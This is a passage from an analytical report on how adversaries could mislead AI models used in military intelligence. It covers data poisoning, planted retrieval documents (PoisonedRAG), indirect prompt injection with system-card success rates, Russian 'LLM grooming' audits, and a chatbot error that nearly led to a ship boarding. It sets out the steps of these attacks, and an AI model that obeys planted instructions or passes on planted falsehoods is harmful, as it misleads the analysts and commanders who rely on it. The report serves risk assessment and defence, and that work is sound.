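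The experiments also left out a stage that many frontier developers now add between pretraining and post-training, in which they give extra weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how this stage affects poison. Large companies also post-train their models for much longer than these studies did. In Souly's experiments, further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor, so longer post-training might help. However, the rate of decay varied with how the poison had been mixed in, and three cases were too few to show why.

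The experiments also didn't test the case that matters most here, in which an analyst's model summarizes a folder of reports about one obscure place. The researchers planted beliefs about subjects such as printers, rivers and car makers, then asked the model about them directly. A faint bias from pretraining might not affect a summary when the reports plainly describe grain, but it might tip the summary when they are ambiguous, for example when a satellite analyst has written that the crates could be farm machinery or missile parts. The experiments didn't measure the effect in either situation.

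Developers could estimate the risk more closely by planting harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several doses, and checking which survive to the end, as Zhang and colleagues propose. They could also plant a harmless false claim about an invented town to measure how many documents it takes to make a full-sized model repeat a claim about a place that nobody else has written about.

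## Estimating the risk from planted documents and hidden instructions

An adversary who wants a false claim in next week's intelligence summary has no need to touch a model's training data. He can write a document, leave it where the military collects, and wait for the retrieval software to pass it to the model. The weights don't change, so the filters, dilution and post-training that make data poisoning hard to predict don't come into it. His chance of success is a product of three other probabilities:

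P(claim reaches analyst) = P(document enters the collection) × P(software retrieves it) × P(model repeats its claim)

Researchers have tested whether systems retrieve planted documents and repeat what they say, but in the best-known experiments they put the documents into the collection themselves. An outsider would find this much easier with some collections than with others. A search tool that covers the open web may pick up a new page within days. A forged logbook that the enemy leaves in an abandoned headquarters enters the collection only if soldiers find it and someone scans it and judges it worth keeping.

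### How the software chooses what the model reads

Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts each document into passages. An encoder, which is a small language model, converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages about similar things get similar lists. The software stores these lists as an index. When an analyst asks what is in the warehouse, the encoder converts the question too, and the software scores every passage T against the question Q:

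score(Q, T) = f(Q) · g(T)

Here f and g are the encoders for questions and passages (often the same encoder), and the dot means the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It then gives the model the k highest-scoring passages. In many experiments k is five.

The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, even if the passage is false or an enemy officer wrote it. An operator can filter by source or date, but a forger has an advantage over honest authors in matching the question's subject. A genuine patrol report may mention the warehouse once, in a paragraph about road conditions, while a forger can devote a whole page to it.

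Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions that a planted text must meet. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the research name for this arrangement.) The text must rank among the top k passages, and it must lead the model to the false answer once the model reads it. Some older attacks met only one condition. Strings of random characters, tuned to match questions, nearly always reached the model but produced the attacker's answer for only 1% to 3% of questions. Texts tuned only to sway the model never ranked high enough for the model to see them, and they produced the attacker's answer no more often.

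### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues tried to meet both conditions. They used three public collections, two of Wikipedia passages and one of general web text, each holding between 2.7 million and 8.8 million passages. For each collection, they picked 100 questions with short factual answers, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five planted texts per question. Part of each text resembled the question. GPT-4 wrote the rest, about 30 words supporting the wrong answer, in about two tries on average.

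In the harder version of the test, the attacker couldn't see the collection, query the model or examine the search software. The eight models tested still gave the attacker's answer to between 88% and 99% of the questions. Without planted texts, the main test model answered 70% to 83% correctly.

The size of the collection, 8.8 million texts, is nearly irrelevant because the model reads only what the software retrieves. Zou and colleagues planted five texts and the software retrieved five passages, of which between 4.4 and 5 on average were forgeries. A person given only five forged reports would probably get the answer wrong too. When the researchers passed more passages to the model, so that it also read some genuine ones, the attack succeeded less often.

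Reading more passages helps only if the archive contains enough honest text on the subject. It will have plenty about a capital's main airport but may have only two reports about a grain warehouse, in which case the model will read mostly forgeries however many passages the software retrieves. An experiment with mostly forged passages may therefore look unfair for a well-documented subject but be fairly realistic for a data void, a subject with little written about it. Many possible targets are obscure places of this kind.

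The researchers also planted the false passages without the part written to match the question. This is closer to ordinary propaganda, which isn't written with search software in mind. The attack still worked on 69% and 100% of the questions in the two Wikipedia collections and 57% in the web collection, where only 36% of the passages the model read were forgeries. These results suggest that an attack can succeed even when most of the passages the model reads are genuine, but they are averages over 100 questions, so they don't show how a model treats one forgery beside four honest reports.

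There are good reasons not to apply these percentages directly to a military system. The models date from 2023 or earlier. The attacker also knew the exact question, but this matters less than it seems, because Zou and colleagues found that rewording the question was not a sufficient defence, and an enemy can guess that someone will eventually ask what is in a particular building. The scoring also slightly overstated the attack's success, because it counted any answer containing the attacker's phrase. When the researchers read the answers themselves, the success rate against GPT-4 on one collection fell from 97% to 92%.

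### Later attacks and newer models

One forged report would be easier for an intelligence service to plant than five, and would arouse less suspicion. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes two versions of an attack limited to a single text per question, and reports that both beat the earlier methods on several sets of questions. When the system retrieves five passages, one forgery leaves four places for honest ones, so the attack has to work even when they contradict it. For well-documented subjects, this result is therefore more worrying than Zou's, which needed five forgeries to crowd out everything else.

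Planted documents can also stop a system from answering. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a critique of shortcuts in how researchers benchmark defences, cites earlier work on "blocker" documents that jam retrieval in this way. An enemy who can't make the model call a missile store a grain warehouse might settle for preventing an answer, though an analyst would at least notice the missing answer.

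Tests have begun to cover newer models, but their tasks have changed less. *GuardRAG* (2026), which proposes a defence, ran three known attacks with five planted texts on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as well as older models. But it used the same three sets of questions and the same three retrievers as Zou and colleagues, and its default model was Llama-2-13B, from 2023. Quiz questions about Wikipedia are a poor test of how a model would handle conflicting field reports.

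A current model may well do better than GPT-4 did when honest and forged reports disagree, because it can compare them at length before it answers. It has much less evidence that anything is wrong when all the reports are forged and agree with each other. Audits that ask public chatbots about false Russian claims come closer to field conditions, but the news covers the subjects of those claims heavily. Assessors can get a more relevant number themselves by adding harmless forgeries about an invented site to a copy of the archive, asking the system an analyst's questions and counting the false answers. This costs much less than planting text in a large pretraining run.

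### Documents that give orders

Indirect prompt injection uses the same route, but the planted document contains an instruction. The model receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text, so it may follow the planted instruction instead of summarising it.

Greshake and colleagues (2023) named the problem and gave the first systematic account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. They demonstrated it on applications they had built and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. An attacker could affect people he had no contact with because the chatbot fetched his text for them.

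Conventional software can keep commands and data in separate channels, and some newer designs try to do the same around a language model. The model has no such barrier inside it and relies on a learned habit of treating commands and data differently. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. However, the learned habit has become much stronger since then.

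The most detailed figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The security firm Gray Swan built the main shared test with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. It uses attacks found in public competitions that worked on more than one model. The table gives results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)).

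| Model | Test | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 | None | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | None | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 | Any in the public service | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | Any in the public service | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | Not stated | 27.0% |
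| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, trained attacker | 200 per scenario | None | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, trained attacker | 200 per scenario | Input probes | 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser | 10 per scenario | None | 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser | 10 per scenario | Input probes and action filter | 0 of 129 scenarios |

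Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested on both, did worse on the larger one. Sol's results do allow a rough comparison: Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on one set, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's on the other. Opus 5 therefore looks more resistant, even though Astra had its safeguards on and Opus 5 did not.

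OpenAI also reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23%. The attacker was GPT-Red, an automated system that OpenAI built partly because the usual robustness tests had become too easy for its latest models (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so a high score against GPT-Red is unsurprising, and Gray Swan's figure is better evidence.

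Attack success rates have fallen quickly. In an earlier Gray Swan test in late 2025, a single strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases and ten attempts did so in 33.6%, the best result among the models compared, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. On Anthropic's browser test, with no added safeguards, 31.5% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but it also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

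### Reading a success rate

A state can plant more than one document, so the rate for a single attempt is of little use. Nor can an assessor work out the rate for many attempts from it. In the coding test, 0.56% of all attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the share of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200 ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

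Anthropic found that attacks eventually succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios, or about 33%. The model was weak in those scenarios and resisted all 200 attempts in the others. A buyer should ask how many scenarios an attacker eventually broke, and which ones.

An attack success rate measured on one kind of work may be badly wrong for another. Claude Mythos 5 looked very resistant on the Gray Swan test, with an attack success rate of 2.6% after 15 attempts. In the browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded, and attackers succeeded at least once in 71 of the 129 scenarios. VentureBeat found a similar gap in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks on that model in a restricted coding environment failed every time in 200 attempts. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with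 them.

The gap is serious for intelligence work because Gray Swan's attacks are meant to make a model do something irreversible, such as leak private data, delete files or send money, whereas an enemy who wants a strike on the wrong building only needs the model to omit a sentence. The best result in the table, 0 of 129, also depends partly on a filter that blocks dangerous outgoing actions. That filter would not stop a slanted summary, which contains no such action. The probes, which check incoming text for instruction-like wording, might still catch the file.

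The Pentagon says it no longer uses Anthropic's models, which have the lowest attack success rates, and it now relies on rivals such as Google and OpenAI. Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* puts the success rate in May 2026 at 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 27.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. It gives only one figure for each model, which doesn't show what a persistent attacker could do, and all three models have successors. VentureBeat found in June that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published different kinds of safety documents, so quick comparisons based on those are also unreliable.

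The size of the model also matters. On the smaller Gray Swan set, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 30.4% and 43.9% for Terra and Luna, the less capable versions. An organisation processing millions of pages a day will be tempted to use a cheaper model for the first sift, which is where hostile text arrives. Cheaper models may be becoming more resistant, however. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

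No developer's models have resisted every attack across all these tests without extra safeguards. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeeded against frontier models from every provider during long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but its tasks resemble an analyst's work more closely than those in most tests.

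### Documents that only lie

A forged inspection report that lists missile parts in the warehouse does not need to contain instructions or odd wording, and a model that summarises it accurately has done what the analyst asked.

Nothing in the table above applies to this case. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't teach it to doubt what the documents claim. A probe that detects instructions won't flag the forged inspection report, because the report contains none. Cutting the success rate of indirect prompt injection to zero would therefore not make the report any less dangerous.

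Planted falsehoods worked better than planted instructions even in 2024, when models readily followed such instructions. Zou and colleagues tested both methods on the same questions, aiming for the same wrong answers. The falsehoods succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of questions in the three collections, and the instructions on 62%, 93% and 71%. Part of the difference arose because the software retrieved the instructions less often. The gap was only six percentage points in the collection where it retrieved nearly all of both. Models have since become far better at ignoring planted instructions, so a sensible adversary would now put most of his effort into planting falsehoods.

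Some forgeries fall between false reports and hidden instructions. A document can claim to correct earlier reports, or to come from a more senior office. Such a claim is a statement of fact, so a model that ignores instructions may still accept it and discount every genuine report in the folder. Military archives are full of real corrections, so a model that distrusted all of them would be useless.

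How far the model is at fault depends on the question. If the analyst asks what is in the inspection report, repeating the claim is correct. If he asks what is in the warehouse, a good answer would note that the claim rests on one document of uncertain origin and that a patrol saw grain there in March. A model can do this only if the software supplies the source of each passage. Many of the clues that expose a forgery, such as the wrong paper or a courier who shouldn't have had it, are lost when someone turns the document into plain text.

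### Comparing the routes

| | Data poisoning | Planted document that lies | Planted document with hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Probably thousands of texts or more for a false belief | One to five texts in experiments, plus the cost of getting them collected | Similar, but current models defeat most attempts |
| Speed | Months, until a developer trains and releases a model | As soon as the software indexes the document | As soon as the software indexes the document |
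| Precision | Low for beliefs, and every user of the model gets the same poison | High: one place, one week | High, if the software retrieves it for the right question |
| Detectability | Poor, especially for backdoors | Poor from the text alone, but the file stays available for checking | Better, because the wording stands out |
| Reversibility | Usually needs retraining or another model | Delete the file and recheck reports that used it | Delete the file and recheck reports that used it |

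For misleading a model about a particular target in a particular week, planting a false document is better than data poisoning on almost every point of comparison. Its main weakness is that the target's intelligence service must first collect the document, and the experiments don't measure how hard that is to arrange. Data poisoning makes more sense for an adversary with broad aims and plenty of time, such as one who wants every model to describe his government favorably. It also leaves less evidence in any one system.

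OWASP, a non-profit group that catalogues software risks, warns in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* that backdoors are hard to test for. It recommends keeping user-supplied text in a searchable store, because an operator can change the store without retraining the model. This guidance supports the table on detection and repair.

Deleting a planted file repairs only the archive. An analyst may already have copied its claim into a report, and another analyst may have cited that report. An operator can trace those copies only if the system recorded which passages the model read for each answer.

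### What a classified network changes

In April 2026, Israel's Institute for National Security Studies published *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a long study of the military risk supported by the country's defence ministry. Hershkovitz argues that an adversary may be able to poison a classified system without breaching it, by placing corrupted material where the system is likely to take it in, such as in imported news feeds, social media posts or captured files.

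Secrecy keeps the attacker from querying the system to see whether his forgery worked, and from knowing which honest reports it will compete with. But the attacker in Zou's harder test had no access to the collection or the model either, and he still succeeded with most questions. Secrecy hinders hidden instructions more, because an order to send stolen files to an outside address should fail on a network with no outside connection, though an order to slant a summary doesn't need one.

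The Pentagon's models are versions of commercial products, so an attacker can also practise on the public versions. Anthropic's coding test gives some idea of how well this works, because the attacking software had trained on earlier models before it was tested on Opus 5. When Opus 5 had no added safeguards, the software succeeded in a third of the scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. But an enemy who planted 200 files containing instructions to a language model would probably be discovered.

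The border of a classified network is also a useful place to check documents. Every outside file has to cross it, so the operator can record where each file came from and when it arrived, and pass that record to the model with the text. Scanning files for malicious software there does not detect a false inspection report. Border checks also do not stop an insider. Zou and colleagues point out that an employee could add texts to a private collection, and on a classified network that employee would have a clearance.

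Analysts who doubt a summary may get little help from outside sources. Hershkovitz warns that people and AI systems increasingly draw on the same public sources, so an analyst who checks a model's output against Wikipedia may find the same planted text there. Imported copies also go out of date. If a news site withdraws a false story the day after a classified network copies it, the model on that network keeps retrieving the story until someone refreshes the copy.

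## Telling deliberate seeding from gaps in the record: the Pravda network

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the false text themselves, so they knew where it was and why it was there. An assessor in the field usually starts with a model that has repeated a false claim that suits an enemy, and has to work out whether the enemy wrote the claim for models, wrote it for people, or just happened to publish the only page on the subject. The best-documented case is a group of pro-Russian websites that researchers call the Pravda network, after the Russian word for truth.

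### A news network with almost no readers

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard is a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The network has about 150 web domains aimed at 49 countries. Its software copies, translates and posts items from Russian state media, officials and Telegram channels, and it publishes no original content.

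The usual figure for the Pravda network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is a projection from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit. The project counted the articles that ten of the network's 97 sites published in 48 hours in early 2025, then scaled the count up to the whole network and a full year. One Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The true figure is probably higher, because the sample did not include the site aimed at the United States, which alone published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. But many of the articles are copies or translations of each other.

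Hardly anyone reads the Pravda network's sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and the median Telegram channel had eight followers. The sites have no search function, and scrolling sometimes fails. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the intended audience was probably software, such as the crawlers that collect text for search engines and training data. It named the technique "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

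This is a reasonable inference, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The American Sunlight Project lists two other possible motives, which could operate alongside the first. The network may be trying to saturate the web so that people and other sites pick the material up, or to make a claim seem true by repeating it in several places. Bad design would also suit a contractor who is paid by volume. The launch date is disputed. The American Sunlight Project dates the network's creation to February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, and treats this timing as evidence. NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT, in which case whoever built the network probably had another purpose, though they could have found a new use for it later.

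John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, has given the most direct statement of intent. In January 2025 he told a round table there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has spread stories that Dougan invented, but NewsGuard gives no evidence that he runs it or speaks for the people who do.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

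In a March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had carried. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with wording meant to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

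*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, four times each from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a false claim.

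Much of the gap probably comes from how the two teams worded their questions. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, yes or no, and none of the answers cited Pravda. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's answers came from leading or malicious prompts and the rest from neutral ones, but it didn't publish a separate rate of false answers for each style. Four chatbots did falsely answer yes to a neutral question about whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump.

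The studies also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot advised caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Ten of the answers they classed as not supporting disinformation presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports". That may be acceptable in a public chatbot, but it could do real damage in an intelligence summary. Telling an analyst that reports conflict about what is in the warehouse gives the forgery the same weight as the patrol report.

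The date may also have helped the chatbots in the second audit. By late April, any chatbot that searched the web could find NewsGuard's own article, which identifies five of the 13 claims as false.

The subject of a question affected how often chatbots cited Pravda at least as much as its wording did. The appendices by Alyukov and colleagues list the citations for each question. Three questions concerned broad claims that news organisations had widely debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. Questions about five claims taken from NewsGuard produced 14 citations in 160 answers. Questions about five obscure claims that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon biological laboratories in Armenia, produced 20 citations in 160 answers. All 20 came from Copilot, which cited Pravda in half of its 40 answers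 to those questions. An auditor could therefore have reported a rate of 0% by asking only the broad questions, or 50% by testing only Copilot on the obscure ones.

The effective sample is also smaller than 416 answers, because repeating a question to the same chatbot mostly gave the same result. All 34 citations came from five pairings of a question with a chatbot.

Results for one version of a chatbot may not hold for the next. In a small extra test by Alyukov and colleagues, Grok-3 supported false claims in 10% of answers and Grok-2 in none. A 2026 audit by the British think tank Demos used claims from a different Russian outlet, one under EU sanctions, and found that 16.6% of answers used the outlet's material in a way that could spread the propaganda (lasi.lv, *Pētījums*). OpenAI replied that the model Demos had tested was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT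 service.

Both audits also leave the source of the false answers uncertain. Based on the percentages that Alyukov and colleagues report, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited a Pravda site. In NewsGuard's audit, about 150 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to a Pravda article containing such a claim. The network copies material from sources such as Russian state television and Telegram channels, so a chatbot can pick up the same falsehood directly from them. Neither team tested a comparison set of false claims that the network had never carried, which would have shown how much the network adds.

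### When no one else has written about the subject

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda citations to data voids, where a few bad sources dominate the search results. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions, but the links appeared almost only in answers to narrow ones.

But the same pattern also fits deliberate flooding, which should work best on narrow subjects, where nothing competes with it. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that this one does, because the network translates everything from its pro-Kremlin sources whether or not Western media cover the subject. However, when software does the copying, the operator saves little effort by being selective. He can publish everything and let it take effect on subjects with no competing coverage.

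An invented event also creates its own data void. Honest newspapers had no reason to write about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia before someone invented the story. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) similarly warns that adversaries can create such gaps as well as exploit them. Its test used only subjects where a void demonstrably existed. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128. "Contested" is a looser standard than "false", but these are recent models, and the rates are so far above 5% that the choice of subjects must account for much of the difference.

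The choice between "data void" and "deliberate seeding" is often a false one, because a lack of reliable text on a subject (a data void) may lead someone to plant text about it (seeding).

Alyukov and colleagues think ordinary users will rarely see this material, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail. That may be true for the public, but the reassurance doesn't apply to intelligence analysts, who routinely ask such questions.

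### From the archive to the weights

Most of the chatbots in the two audits could search the web, so their false answers might have come from either a live search or training. To examine training separately, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched the Common Crawl archive. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, reports that the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site makes collection easy by giving crawlers a full list of its pages.

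Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, so 40,000 articles are a tiny share, and a developer's filters would remove many of them. At the 7.2% survival rate that Graf and colleagues found for ordinary pages with comments, about 2,900 articles would remain, spread across every subject the site covers. By comparison, fine-tuning a model to accept a single invented fact took 2,000 to 10,000 documents. DFRLab's prediction that the material "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers on Russian foreign policy goes further than the evidence. DFRLab cites the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but that backdoor made models produce gibberish after a trigger.

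DFRLab also tested whether a model had been trained on archived propaganda. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no post-training, the opening sentence of a known article and had it continue the text. If the continuation matches the original almost word for word, the article was very probably in the model's training data.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Recalled by Llama 3.1 405B |
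|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian state broadcaster RT on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, January 2023 | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Press release for a Chinese state television documentary, March 2023 | Archived as readable text | Almost word for word |
| A news site from Doppelgänger, a Russian influence campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
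| News pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms | Empty pages, because their text loads by script | No |
| Pravda's English-language site | 37 articles by November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | Too recent for this model |

The last row is the most important. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda content existed, so the test can't show whether the network has reached any model's weights. The RT article isn't evidence that it has, because RT is an openly Russian broadcaster with about 14 million visits a month, and a developer who collects news from the web will pick up its articles even if nobody aimed them at a model.

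The Doppelgänger result suggests that getting thousands of pages into the archive may achieve very little, but it doesn't prove that the pages had no effect. Models tend to memorise passages that are repeated in their training data, so a model could learn a claim from many differently worded articles without being able to recite any of them. A model can also recite an article without treating it as true, so an assistant built from this Llama model might still answer that the laboratories story is false.

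The number of articles a site publishes is also a poor guide to how often chatbots cite it when they search the web. The German broadcaster NDR found that the Pravda network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, yet chatbots cited Pravda in answer to only two of NDR's 30 queries, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

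### A suspicion that the data didn't support

A case from Latvia shows how easily an assessor can mistake a search engine's normal behaviour for an attack. Before the 2026 parliamentary election, researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga asked several popular models more than 50 questions about it. The centre's director, Jānis Sārts, said that Russian propaganda had influenced about 40% of answers in Russian and very few in Latvian. A similar test in another country had found nothing comparable. He concluded that someone had most likely poisoned the models deliberately, as reported in bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается* (2026).

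Two months later his own centre published a much larger study that pointed the other way. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews. Sources that a hostile state owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. But the rate did not rise as the election approached, although one would expect it to in a campaign to influence the vote. In Sweden, which also held an election, the rate for answers in Russian was 20.9%, which means much of the effect was linked to the language. The researchers mainly blame the way assistants choose sources.

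Only 44 of the assistants' 4,531 citations of hostile sources were to the covert Pravda network, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. The assistants cited Russia's foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik far more often. Gaps in the record don't explain the hostile citations either, because they appeared most often on well-documented subjects. Russian institutions have spent decades filling the Russian-language web with their own material, and searches in Russian return it.

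The study measured citations, and the answers were generally factual, but the findings are still relevant to intelligence work because much of the open-source material about a country is in that country's language. Question wording affected the results here too. When the researchers asked about discrimination against Latvia's Russian speakers, 80% of answers cited a hostile source, compared with 56.7% when they asked neutrally about minority-language rights.

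The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* defines grooming as mass-producing false narratives with the intent of manipulating what models say. It estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month, and offers this as a measure of exposure to "groomed" answers. But the Latvian study shows that a model can give a Russian-influenced answer without anyone having targeted the model, so even a large count of such answers can't establish intent.

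### Working back from a false answer

An assessor who suspects that an enemy has seeded a claim has five questions to answer, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the next. For example, a model can retrieve a page that no training crawl has collected.

| Question | Test | What a yes leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text in the crawl? | Search the archive for the site's addresses and for distinctive sentences from its articles | Whether the developer's filters kept it |
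| Is it in the weights? | Switch off search, then ask about the claim and try the opening-sentence test. Repeat with a model trained before the claim appeared | Whether the model learned it from this source or another |
| Did the software retrieve it live? | Switch on search and read the log of retrieved passages | Whether the model relied on it |
| Did the model repeat it as true? | Ask neutrally, in several wordings and languages, and include similar false claims that the suspect never published | Who wrote the claim, and for whom |
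| Did someone intend it for models? | Look for orders, contracts or messages, and for changes in the sites that only make sense if the readers are machines | Whether the attempt caused this particular answer |

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that users attach to posts on X. The network's claims can therefore also enter a corpus through other people's pages, and searching for the network's addresses alone would miss many of them.

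Chatbots retrieve Pravda's pages and sometimes repeat them as true, mostly on obscure subjects. The network's operators are plausibly targeting language models, and Dougan's speech makes this more plausible, but no one has yet published an order or contract showing it.

An assessor judging only whether a system is reliable can leave intent open, since a false claim misleads the analyst whether or not someone planted it. Intent matters more for predicting what happens after a repair. If the cause is a lack of reporting, adding good sources should fix the problem. If someone is targeting the model, they will respond to the repair. NewsGuard warns that the Pravda network keeps adding domains, so a list of blocked sites soon goes out of date.

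The auditors tested public assistants, most of which could search the open web, and DFRLab tested a model with no search. None of them tested a military system. A system that searches a classified archive will have different sources and gaps, so neither the 5% nor the 70% estimates its error rate. Its operator could run most of these tests better than outsiders can, by switching retrieval off and reading the logs, but would still need the developer's help to search the training data.

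## Following a false claim from a document to a strike decision

A chatbot's false answer about a ship or a warehouse harms nobody until someone acts on it. An analyst has to pass it on, a planning staff has to build an operation around it, and a commander has to approve the operation. Each of them has a chance to notice the mistake. In September 2026, CNN reported that a false answer had nearly led to an armed boarding.

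### The Chinese cargo ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command was studying a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. Ynetnews, citing CNN, reports that the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, from government databases. It falsely answered that the ship was carrying components linked to a nuclear weapons programme.

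The analyst then used AI again to format the answer as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Commanders took the report to be accurate and began preparing to stop the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Four sources told CNN that the military had moved towards an interception. Two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Officials examined the report more closely only at that point. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot and that it had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

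The whole account rests on unnamed sources. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The type of chatbot may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as Hindustan Times reports.

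CNN's sources blamed the chatbot and did not describe any adversary. The case therefore shows the path a false claim can take, but it is not an example of an attack. Nobody has published the passages the chatbot read, so outsiders cannot check the sources' account of the cause.

### What each step removed

The false claim became harder to question each time it changed form.

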